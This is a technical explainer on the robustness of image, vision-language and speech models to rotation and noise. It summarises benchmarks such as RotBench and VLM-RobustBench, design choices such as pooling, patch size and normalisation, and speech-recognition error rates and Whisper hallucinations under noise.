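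Two other methods worked better. One draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on whichever gives the largest error, which makes training take about six times as long. The other runs the trained model on several randomly transformed copies of the input and takes the most common answer, so the running time grows with the number of copies. With these methods, the paper's best ImageNet model reached 56% accuracy under the worst combination.

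Another approach penalises the network for changing its output. In Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, one version of the quantity that training minimises is

ordinary loss + λ × ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖²,

where *x*′ is a transformed copy of the image *x*, the double bars measure the distance between the two outputs, and λ sets how much that distance matters. On CIFAR-10, penalties of this kind removed about a fifth of the worst-case errors that earlier augmentation methods had left, without more computation.

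Yang and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, robustness to rotation need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, provided that rotating an image never changes its correct label. On photographs of house numbers, which are naturally slanted in various directions, the more robust networks were also more accurate on the ordinary test images.

### Building rotation into the network

The design of a rotation-equivariant network protects it against rotation. Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced a well-known version in 2016. Its first layer makes four copies of each kernel, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and slides all four over the image. The four copies of the edge kernel described above give these responses:

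| Copy of the kernel turned by | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the edge | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Response after the edge turns by 90° | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

When the edge turns, the same four numbers move one place along. The next layer takes all four sets of responses as input and has four turned versions of each of its kernels, so its responses shift in the same way, as do those of later layers. At the end, the network takes the maximum or the average over the four orientations and all positions. The maximum in the table is 3 in both rows, so the final answer does not depend on which way the edge faced.

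The guarantee is exact for quarter turns, as long as the layers that shrink the grid treat all four sides alike. Keeping every second position on a grid of even width breaks this condition, because the kept positions are not symmetric about the centre. The network must also apply each kernel four times, or eight if the design includes mirror images, so it needs either more computation or fewer distinct kernels.

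Running an ordinary network on all four quarter turns of the input and averaging the outputs gives the same guarantee. This needs no retraining but takes four times as long, and the average includes outputs for three orientations the network may have rarely seen.

A network built for quarter turns offers no guarantee for a turn of 10 degrees. One of the main results of Yang and colleagues is that ordinary networks trained with their penalty beat specially designed equivariant ones. But on CIFAR-10, the equivariant network was built for quarter turns and reflections, while the test used turns of at most 30 degrees. The result is good evidence that training works better for a slightly tilted camera, but little evidence about microscope or satellite pictures, which can arrive any way up.

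### RotBench

Vision-language models train on far more pictures than these classifiers, but the leading models of 2025 still failed a simple test of rotation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models a photograph and asked whether it had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. The benchmark has 350 images in two sets, one of 300 and one of 50, with 25 images in both. The researchers cropped the photographs to squares so that their shape could not reveal the rotation, and discarded any that looked much the same in every orientation.

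The smaller set contains pictures with subtler clues, such as a blank projector screen whose orientation is clear only from the couches around it. Three people answered the questions for this set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models were not told to reason first. Guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
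| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 25 | 48 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

A high score at 0 degrees is weak evidence that a model can recognize rotation, because a model that always answers "upright" would also get one. The small open model Molmo-7B-O scored 100% at 0 degrees and 0% at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. On the larger set, where the images have more obvious clues, GPT-4o scored 99% at 0 degrees, 69% at 90, 93% at 180 and 19% at 270, so the easier images did not help at 270 degrees.

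Many of the errors come from confusing 90 with 270 degrees. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only which way a sideways picture had turned, it answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of the time, regardless of the true direction. GPT-5 did better on this narrower question, getting 78 of 100 right. It scored only 41% and 59% in the main test partly because it often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

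The researchers gave models captions, boxes around the objects, lists of how the objects were arranged, depth maps and outlines, but none of these reliably raised the scores. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 40 example images with the correct answers did not help either. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly helped with upside-down pictures, but gains at 90 degrees often came with losses at 270, or the reverse.

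Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores rose to 71% at 90 degrees and 74% at 270 degrees when it was shown the picture in all four orientations at once and told to find the most familiar one, then use it to work out the original picture's rotation. With the same instructions, o3 improved to 75% at 270 degrees but fell to 31% at 90 degrees.

Voting worked best for GPT-4o. Software turns the unknown picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks about each copy separately and subtracts the extra turn from each answer to get four votes. One copy is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises both. The other two are sideways in opposite directions, so a model that always answers "90" for a sideways picture gets one of them right, making three correct votes out of four. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, improving greatly at 90 and 270 degrees but slightly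 worsening at 0 and 180. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rarely recognised upside-down pictures, reached only 52% to 56%. The method needs four model calls per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

Training on 1,000 other photographs brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to about 80% on upside-down pictures. Its scores on pictures rotated 90 and 270 degrees kept fluctuating, with one rising as the other fell.

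### Is the angle missing or unused?

Niu and colleagues suggest that the image encoder may not pass on enough information to tell the two sideways directions apart. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this kind of explanation in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They rotated six photographs in one-degree steps and fed the copies to the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and another open model. For each photograph, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the angle from the encoder's output. The average error was below 3 degrees on angles left out of the fitting, although the complete models failed when asked for the angle in words.

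So the encoder's output contains the angle, at least for a picture whose other angles were used to fit the formula. It is harder to find a formula that works on any picture. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar formulas to pairs of pictures of objects turning about a vertical axis, as on a turntable, and tested them on objects left out of the fitting. The formulas detected almost perfectly whether an object had turned, but gave only a rough estimate of how far. Those rough estimates were still better than the models' own answers. This suggests that the encoder records the angle in a form that is hard to read across different pictures, and that the language model doesn't use all of the information that can be read.

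### Naming, answering and imagining

A model that cannot name a picture's orientation may still answer questions about it correctly. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested models and conventional text-recognition programs on scanned receipts, first upright and then in a mixed set with equal shares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It scored them by the percentage of fields, such as the total or the date, that they read correctly.

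| | All upright | Four orientations mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 29.1 |
| Tesseract | 49.1 | 24.1 |
| docTR | 64.5 | 15.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash read rotated pages almost as well as upright ones, but when English forms were turned to one of 12 angles, it named the angle correctly only 22% of the time. Asking it whether a page is turned is therefore a poor way to decide whether to trust its reading. The text-recognition program docTR needs upright pages. On a mix of upright and rotated receipts, it scored about a quarter of its upright score, which is what it would get by reading only the upright ones. When a separate classifier turned the pages upright first, docTR's score returned to 63.1.

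Qiu and colleagues showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of true pairs of photographs, 85% of sketches and 70% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The false pairs of photographs were different pictures, so a model can often answer by recognising the subject. With unfamiliar characters, it can only compare the shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to nearly every pair, so it found almost no true pairs but still had about 50% accuracy overall.

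Models do even worse when they have to imagine the rotation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models short strings of characters and asked what each string would read after a 180-degree rotation. The correct answer reverses the order of the characters and rotates each one, so 68 becomes 89. Most of the models read both the original and rotated strings well when shown them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, read 99.4% of each correctly, but predicted the rotated string from the original only 0.3% of the time. The best model predicted 6.1% correctly.

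The models also did badly when given the strings as typed text, so trouble reading images does not fully explain the failures. In one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal values partly resembled those produced when it was shown the rotated string, but the final layers favoured the original. All nine models are small, so these scores do not show what the largest models can do.

For a deployed system, the most important ability is usually answering correctly when the image is rotated. Identifying the angle of rotation matters if the software relies on the model to rotate the image upright, and imagining a rotation matters for tasks such as planning how a robot should move a part. A low score on one of these abilities does not imply a low score on the others.

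### Newer models

RotBench's models date from 2024 and 2025, and image understanding has improved since. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed to solve. It still rated their geometric reasoning as no better than a young child's.

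There appears to be no published test of the leading general models of late 2026 on images rotated within the picture plane. The closest results are for objects rotated in three dimensions. In the turntable tests by Wang, Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was 98% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned. It was only 53% accurate at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, compared with 89% for people and 33% for guessing.

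*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a scene after a rotation, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Luna 31% when the closest wrong option was typically 6.8 metres from the right one. They scored 85% and 55% when that distance was typically 31.4 metres. The models can evidently use some information about the rotation, but only imprecisely.

*Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) presents OG-VLM, a specialised model that estimates which way objects face in space. Rotating the input image in its plane could raise the model's error to roughly 84 degrees, while a half turn mainly affected the estimated horizontal direction.

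### When invariance is the wrong goal

A rotation-invariant digit reader has to give 6 and 9 the same answer, because each becomes the other after a half turn. Training on digits rotated by any angle causes a similar problem, because upside-down sixes labelled "6" look just like nines labelled "9", and the network cannot tell them apart. Limiting the rotations to 30 degrees either way avoids this and still covers a sheet of paper fed in crookedly.

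Arrows and spatial relations are more troublesome. After a half turn, an arrow that pointed left points right. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, a quarter turn counter-clockwise puts it below the plate in the picture. The correct answer is then "below" if the question is about the picture, but still "left of" if it is about the table. If a camera has slipped on its mount, the user probably means the table, so software should turn the picture upright before the model answers.

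An equivariant network keeps a separate response for each orientation until its last step, so its designer can still choose whether to use the orientation or discard it. A factory robot can use those responses to decide how to grip a part, while a classifier that only needs the type of part can take their maximum. Before measuring sensitivity, the designer has to decide which range of angles to allow and whether and how the answer should change within it. Otherwise, a rotation test would count a digit classifier as wrong for correctly reading an upside-down 6 as a 9.

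## What decides how much noise a vision model can tolerate?

Noise destroys part of an image's contents, whereas shifts and rotations move them, so no design can make a model invariant to arbitrarily strong noise. A design can reduce the effect of noise by averaging many noisy values early in the network, because their random errors partly cancel.

The broadest search for the design choices that matter is the study of 1,174 pretrained models by Kim and colleagues at the University of Tokyo. They added noise only when testing the models, never in training, and concluded that four choices make a model more robust to Gaussian noise:

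- a larger first kernel, or larger patches in a vision transformer
- a lower input resolution
- average pooling instead of max-pooling
- ordinary supervised training on labelled images instead of CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder to match pictures with their captions

They justify each of the four choices with a mathematical argument about one step of the processing, but their measurements support some choices much better than others.

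### Larger patches and smaller images

Suppose a kernel of width *k* averages the *k*² pixels beneath it, giving each a weight of 1/*k*². If the pixels carry independent noise of variance σ², the output has noise variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

σ² × *k*² × (1/*k*²)² = σ²/*k*².

A kernel 4 pixels wide therefore leaves a sixteenth of the noise energy. By the same formula, doubling a transformer's patch width from 16 to 32 pixels cuts the remaining noise energy to a quarter, a reduction of 6 decibels.

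This holds only for kernels that smooth the image. The edge kernel with rows of −1, 0, 1 has squared weights that add up to 6, so it multiplies the noise variance by six. Real first layers learn a mixture of smoothing kernels and edge detectors. Averaging over a wide area also removes any detail narrower than that area.

Shrinking an image has a similar effect if the software averages pixels. When a picture goes from 384 to 224 pixels across, each new pixel replaces about 1.71² ≈ 2.9 old ones. Averaging them leaves about 0.34 of the noise energy per pixel, so noise of σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale falls to about 0.058. If the software just skips pixels, σ stays at 0.1. Averaging also reduces only the noise that was in the picture before it was shrunk, such as camera noise. If a tester adds noise after resizing, both models get the same σ per pixel, and the smaller image loses this advantage.

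The larger image contains all the information in the smaller one, so a network could in principle do the averaging itself. Whether trained networks do this has to be tested experimentally.

### Places gained and points lost

Kim and colleagues judged robustness mainly by how many places a model moved in the accuracy rankings between clean images and noisy ones (σ from 0.2 to 0.44). They argue that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases, so a model that declines more slowly will overtake others. They compared these changes in rank only between models that differ in one design choice.

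A model's starting place in the ranking limits how far it can move. A model in 1,075th place can climb 1,074 places but fall only 99. The same change in accuracy also moves a model more places where many models have similar accuracy. On clean images, 1.55 points of accuracy spanned 168 places (603 to 771), while 1.21 points spanned only 26 (1,075 to 1,101).

The next table shows both measures for vision transformers that take 224-pixel images. All were trained with the same recipe, starting on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories.

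| Model size | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Points lost | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 | 75.46% | 40.34% | 35.1 | 111 |
| Small | 16 | 81.39% | 62.43% | 19.0 | 165 |
| Small | 32 | 76.00% | 57.14% | 18.9 | 443 |
| Base | 8 | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | 27 |
| Base | 16 | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | 65 |
| Base | 32 | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | 327 |
| Large | 16 | 85.84% | 76.62% | 9.2 | 86 |

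Under noise, the base models with larger patches rose more places in the accuracy ranking but lost more points of accuracy. The study's main comparison has nine pairs of transformers that differ only in patch size. The model with larger patches lost fewer points in four pairs and more in five, but the model with smaller patches was more accurate under noise in all nine. The study nevertheless recommends the base model with 32-pixel patches. That model needs much less compute because it splits each image into 49 patches instead of 196 or 784, but the two versions with smaller patches are 6 and 8 points more accurate on noisy images.

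Comparing models by rank also obscures the effect of model size, which the researchers considered much less important than patch size and resolution. The loss fell from 35.1 points with the tiny model to 9.2 with the large one.

The advice on resolution holds up better. In all 12 pairs that differ only in resolution, the 384-pixel model lost 0.2 to 12.8 points more than its 224- or 256-pixel counterpart. The lower-resolution model was also more accurate under noise in nine of the 12 pairs, though in four of those by less than half a point. So under heavy noise, a higher resolution usually takes more computing without improving accuracy.

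The evidence for larger kernels comes from a separate experiment, in which Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on five smaller image datasets (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars). They varied the width of the first kernel and the resolution. Under noise of σ from 0.1 to 0.22, accuracy was higher with larger first kernels and with lower resolutions. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of ready-made models because the training was the same throughout.

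Kernels and patches behave differently, probably because only kernels overlap. A designer can widen the kernels of a convolutional network without making the grid coarser, but doubling the width of patches leaves a quarter as many of them to represent the image.

### Average or maximum?

Suppose four neighbouring values are all truly 0.5, and each carries noise of σ = 0.1. Average pooling gives 0.5 on average, with a typical error of 0.05. Max-pooling picks the value with the most positive error, so it gives about 0.60 on average.

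Averaging *m* values reduces the noise variance to σ²/*m* and adds no bias. If the underlying values are equal, the maximum of the noisy values is too high by an average of about 1.03σ for 4 values, 1.49σ for 9 and 2.12σ for 36. For a block of four such values, the mean squared error is 0.25σ² with averaging and 1.55σ² with the maximum. If one value is far above the others, the maximum returns that value with its own noise, so the mean squared error is σ².

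When Kim and colleagues replaced the max-pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with averaging, accuracy under noise rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft, from 42.2% to 51.2% on cars and from 41.8% to 49.3% on pets. The gain on everyday objects was 3.6 points. On birds it was 0.7 points, which is less than the usual variation between training runs.

They also trained two variants, ResNet-C and ResNet-D, which have the same first layers. ResNet-C skips positions when shrinking the grid later on, while ResNet-D averages. Averaging was better on all five collections, by 1.3 to 12.7 points. Average pooling has the most consistent support of the four recommendations. It also blurs the grid before skipping positions, which reduces the aliasing that makes networks sensitive to shifts.

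### CLIP and the normalisation constants

When normalising images, CLIP models usually divide pixel values by about 0.26, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5. If a network's output changes by at most *L* times any change in its normalised input, then noise *n* in the pixels can change the output by at most *L*‖*n*‖/*s*, where *s* is the smallest of the dividing constants. For the same *L*, this limit is 0.5/0.2613 ≈ 1.91 times as high with CLIP's constants as with 0.5.

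Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the picture's contrasts as much as the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, so the formula alone does not make CLIP models more sensitive. A network trained on these larger values may also have a smaller *L*.

To test the constants directly, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained transformers on the pet photographs, once with each set of constants. The figures are accuracy under noise.

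| Earlier training | CLIP's constants | Constants of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's version | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, on the LAION-2B collection | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| Supervised, on ImageNet | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Supervised, on ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 92.6% |

The constants clearly matter for the CLIP models, but they explain only part of the gap. The supervised models were well ahead even when both kinds used the same constants. One CLIP model that already had extra training on labelled images reached 87.2% with constants of 0.5, which also suggests that training accounts for much of the gap.

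On ImageNet itself the gap disappears. Under noise, four CLIP versions of the base transformer with 16-pixel patches lost between 14.9 and 18.2 points, and four supervised versions lost between 10.6 and 20.9. An engineer choosing between two particular models would therefore learn little from knowing that one used CLIP.

### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise is a fair description of the electronic noise in a camera sensor. Three other kinds are common in tests:

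- Shot noise comes from counting photons. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average varies by about √*N*, so the error is 10% at 100 photons and 1% at 10,000. Pictures taken in poor light suffer most.
- Speckle noise multiplies each value by a random factor. Black pixels stay black, and bright ones vary most.
- Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, turns some pixels pure black or white and leaves the rest alone.

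Averaging reduces shot noise at the same 1/*k*² rate as Gaussian noise but is less effective against impulses. If one pixel in a 3 by 3 block of 0.5s turns white, the average rises to 0.556 and the maximum to 1. The median, the middle of the nine sorted values, stays at 0.5. In a flat area, the median is correct as long as impulses hit fewer than half of the pixels in the block.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

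Researchers have systematically compared models under such damage since 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the ImageNet-C benchmark. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at several strengths. For each kind of damage, testers add up a model's error rates over all strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error.

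This score favours models that start with high accuracy, while a change of rank has the opposite bias. A model whose error rises from 10% to 30% scores better than one whose error rises from 30% to 40%, although the first model's error rises by twice as many percentage points.

Later studies have often found that vision transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues point out that most of these comparisons treated each family as a whole or mixed different training recipes.

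A comparison in *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) has the same weakness. It tested a base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches and a ResNet-50 on 200 CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian noise had σ = 0.1, probably on the 0-to-1 scale, and the impulse noise affected 10% of the pixels.

| Noise | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Impulse | 62.0% | 10.0% |
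| Speckle | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Shot | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Uniform (every error in a fixed range equally likely) | 93.0% | 76.0% |

With 200 images, chance could move a score by several points, but it could not produce the gaps of 17 to 80 points between the two models under noise. A network that gives every picture the same label would score 10%, because the ten categories are equally common.

Impulse noise did the most damage to the transformer, but it was also stronger than the Gaussian noise. Turning 10% of mid-grey pixels black or white gives a mean squared error of 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, compared with 0.01 for Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. A ranking of noise types means little unless the tester has matched their strengths.

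The two models also differ in more than architecture, since the transformer was trained on ImageNet-21k before CIFAR-10 and was more accurate to begin with. The form of attention, the step in which a transformer's patches exchange information, may matter little. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried five versions and saw so little difference under Gaussian noise that they switched to testing with fog.

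### How much comes from training?

In the 1,174-model study, training affected noise tolerance even when the architecture stayed fixed. Five versions of the base transformer with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images lost between 10.6 and 23.1 points on noisy ImageNet photographs. Among versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the one trained with the original recipe lost 20.9 points, while the one trained with AugReg, a later recipe with more data augmentation and stronger weight regularization, lost 13.3. A version trained with AugReg on only the ordinary ImageNet data lost 16.9. In this series, the better recipe reduced the loss by about 7.5 points and the larger dataset reduced it by about 3.6.

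The recipes differ in several ways at once, so we can't attribute all 7.5 points to augmentation. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from different images and a different noise level. Still, training affects one transformer enough that differences in training could explain much of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. To settle this, researchers would need to compare models of both kinds with the same data, recipe and clean accuracy.

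The most direct remedy in training is noise augmentation, which works like rotation augmentation but adds fresh noise of a randomly chosen σ to each training image. The effect is easiest to see in a model whose score is a weighted sum *w*·*x*, trained to bring the score close to a target *y*. Averaged over noise *n* of level σ, its squared error is

average of (*w*·(*x* + *n*) − *y*)² = (*w*·*x* − *y*)² + σ²‖*w*‖².

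The term that mixes the error with the noise disappears because the noise averages to zero, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty on the length of the weight vector. Training on noisy inputs therefore pushes the model towards smaller weights, which make its score less sensitive to noise. It has a roughly similar effect on deep networks.

The same pressure can weaken a model's response to real fine detail. Fog experiments by Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues illustrate the trade-off. A transformer with standard attention, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, was 67.0% accurate on foggy ones. Training on foggy images raised this to 81.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 81.0%. Augmentation usually mixes clean and damaged images, which should make the loss in clean accuracy smaller, and the figures for noise may differ.

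### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on 869 multiple-choice questions about images. The main comparison covers nine of them, which answered directly without reasoning first. The Gaussian noise had a σ of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. At 0.02, average accuracy was very slightly higher than on clean images, a difference small enough to be chance. At 0.10, the noise was not among the five most harmful of the 42 graded changes for any of the nine models. The fifth most harmful change lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by 5.7 points, so this noise lowered it by at most that much. The strongest resampling of the image lowered the nine models' accuracy by between 26 and 34 points.

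These noise levels are low compared with the 0.2 to 0.44 in the ImageNet experiments. The benchmark's shot noise is much stronger than these levels. Its strength depends on a scale of 25, 10 or 5, where a lower scale means more noise. In the usual formula, the software multiplies each pixel value by the scale, draws a random photon count with the result as its average, and divides that count by the scale. A mid-grey pixel at scale 5 has σ = √(0.5/5) ≈ 0.32. The table uses this formula to convert the three settings to noise levels for pixel values from 0 to 1, and gives the accuracy lost in percentage points.

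| Shot noise scale | Approximate σ at mid-grey | Qwen3-VL (three models) | InternVL3.5 (three models) | Gemma 3 (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

The two Molmo2 models lost an average of 5.6 points at the strongest setting. Size does not explain the differences between families. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model lost more than twice as much as the Qwen models, which range from 4 to 30 billion parameters. Within the InternVL family, the 8-billion-parameter model lost slightly more than the 4-billion one.

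Accuracy on such questions understates how much noise damages the model's vision. Gemma got 85.3% right with clean images and about 41% with no image, so the image added 44.1 points. The strongest shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, or 29% of that gain. On a second benchmark, with university-level questions, the image added only 11.9 points on average, so even a useless image could have lowered accuracy only a little. To measure noise sensitivity, an engineer needs questions that the model can't answer without the image.

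Longer reasoning did not make up for poor images. Across all the changes in the benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 1.9 points when it answered directly and 2.5 when told to reason step by step. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 and 3.2 points, respectively. The other two models, versions of these trained to reason at length, lost 1.8 and 3.0. All four models are open, so the leading commercial systems of late 2026 may do better.

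*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) tested changes in lighting, motion blur and JPEG compression rather than sensor noise, and found that compression badly damaged performance. In the multiple-choice tests by Saxena and colleagues, heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point. The task may explain part of the difference, because a description of a picture can go wrong in many more ways than a choice between a few answers.

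Methods that make a model faster can also lower its tolerance to noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, turns each picture into 576 lists of numbers, called tokens. Some speed-up methods keep only the tokens that get the most attention in the image encoder. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) found that mild Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) replaced 87% of the top 15 tokens. The paper's noise levels run up to 3.0, so they probably apply to normalised pixel values, in which case 0.1 would be about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

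Accuracy hardly changed, because neighbouring patches carry similar information, so the replacements were nearly as good. It dropped sharply with fewer tokens or stronger noise. A noise limit measured on the full model may therefore be too high for a version that discards most of its tokens.

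## Which weaknesses appear in speech, sensor signals, point clouds and non-neural models?

Noise, translation and rotation also affect models that do not process images, but in other forms. A shift in a sound recording is a delay, and a laser scan can rotate in three dimensions. A model that uses a table of measurements has nothing to rotate, but its measurements are still noisy.

### Speech in noise

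Developers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the transcript has one wrong, two missing and one extra, the WER is 40%. WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

*ASR Under Noise* (2025) measured WER against SNR for Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, in Javanese and Sundanese. These are the percentages for the smallest Whisper model in one of the two languages:

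| Training | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 60.4 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 84.0 | 101.5 | 148.9 | 121.8 |
| Speech with added noise | 65.1 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 90.9 | 108.6 | 108.6 |

This model is barely usable even on clean speech. Its errors rise slowly as the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 10 dB, then much faster below that. Training with noise helps only at 5 dB and below, and it makes results on clean speech almost 5 points worse.

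Larger speech models are less sensitive to noise. In *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), Whisper Small and Whisper Large-v3 had similar word error rates on clean speech (4.7% and 4.2%), but the same Gaussian noise raised them to 27.7% and 15.3%, respectively.

Speech recognition errors depend heavily on the kind of noise, so the SNR alone predicts them poorly. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, mixed 300 English recordings with different noises at the same SNR of 5 dB. Whisper's small English model had a WER of 5.6% on the clean recordings, 5.9% with car noise, 7.5% with kitchen noise, 12.3% with cafeteria noise and 35.9% with four people talking. The noises ranked in the same order for all six recogniser set-ups tested.

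Car noise is mostly a low rumble, below the frequencies that distinguish one word from another, so it adds to the total noise power without covering much of the speech. White noise, a steady hiss, covers every frequency, including those of weak consonants such as "s" and "f". In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), white noise at only 10 to 15 dB raised the WER on echoing speech from 8% to 31%.

Competing voices do a different kind of damage. Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, played a story to the speech model wav2vec 2.0 and measured how undecided the model was between 31 symbols, mostly letters, in every 20 milliseconds. The measure was entropy,

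*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each symbol. It is 0 when the model is certain and 4.95 when all 31 are equally likely. At 20 dB, when the story was easy to hear, a rival voice gave an entropy of 0.16 and a steady noise with a speech-like spectrum gave 0.11. The rival voice contains sounds that could belong to the story, while the steady noise does not.

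At 0 dB, a rival voice is easier for the model to handle than continuous noise, because people pause and the model can pick up the story in the gaps. Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, was 0.67 with the rival voice and 0.85 after Bleeck scrambled part of that voice to fill its own gaps. The experiment used only one story and did not count wrong words, but it suggests that a group of talkers is so harmful because they sound like speech and also fill one another's pauses.

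The problem persists in current systems. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial services and two open models, Qwen3-ASR and Whisper Large-v3, in October and November 2026. One test replayed 100 audiobook sentences in a room and recorded them with a distant microphone. The table gives the WER of six systems, in percent.

| System | Original recording | Distant microphone | With television | With several people talking |
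|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.3 | 10.5 | 16.3 | 50.9 |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 17.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 85.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 50.4 | 94.9 |

When people were talking in the background, most errors were missing words, and no system transcribed the background conversation. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings, which accounts for most of its score. Zoom did worse than average with a distant microphone in a quiet room but best with background voices, so testing in a quiet room would have been a bad way to choose a system for an open-plan office.

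Some newer models answer spoken questions without first producing a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared several of these with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. Background voices at 0 dB reduced Gemini's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative from 90.4% to 80.2%, but reduced one pipeline's accuracy by only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of that pipeline to 5.6 points behind it.

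### Invented text

Whisper often writes text for recordings without speech, although the correct transcript is empty. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that Whisper Large-v3 wrote words for 62% of silent clips, 90% of clips of non-speech sounds and 97% of music clips. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) used other sounds and settings and got text for 40% of 301,317 files. About a third of those texts were just "thank you" or "thanks for watching", which are common in the video subtitles that Whisper was trained on.

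Whisper writes its transcript with a language model that predicts each word from the audio and the words already written. When the audio provides little information, the model produces phrases that were common in training. Clip length also affects how often Whisper invents text. In tests by Barański and colleagues, it did so for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

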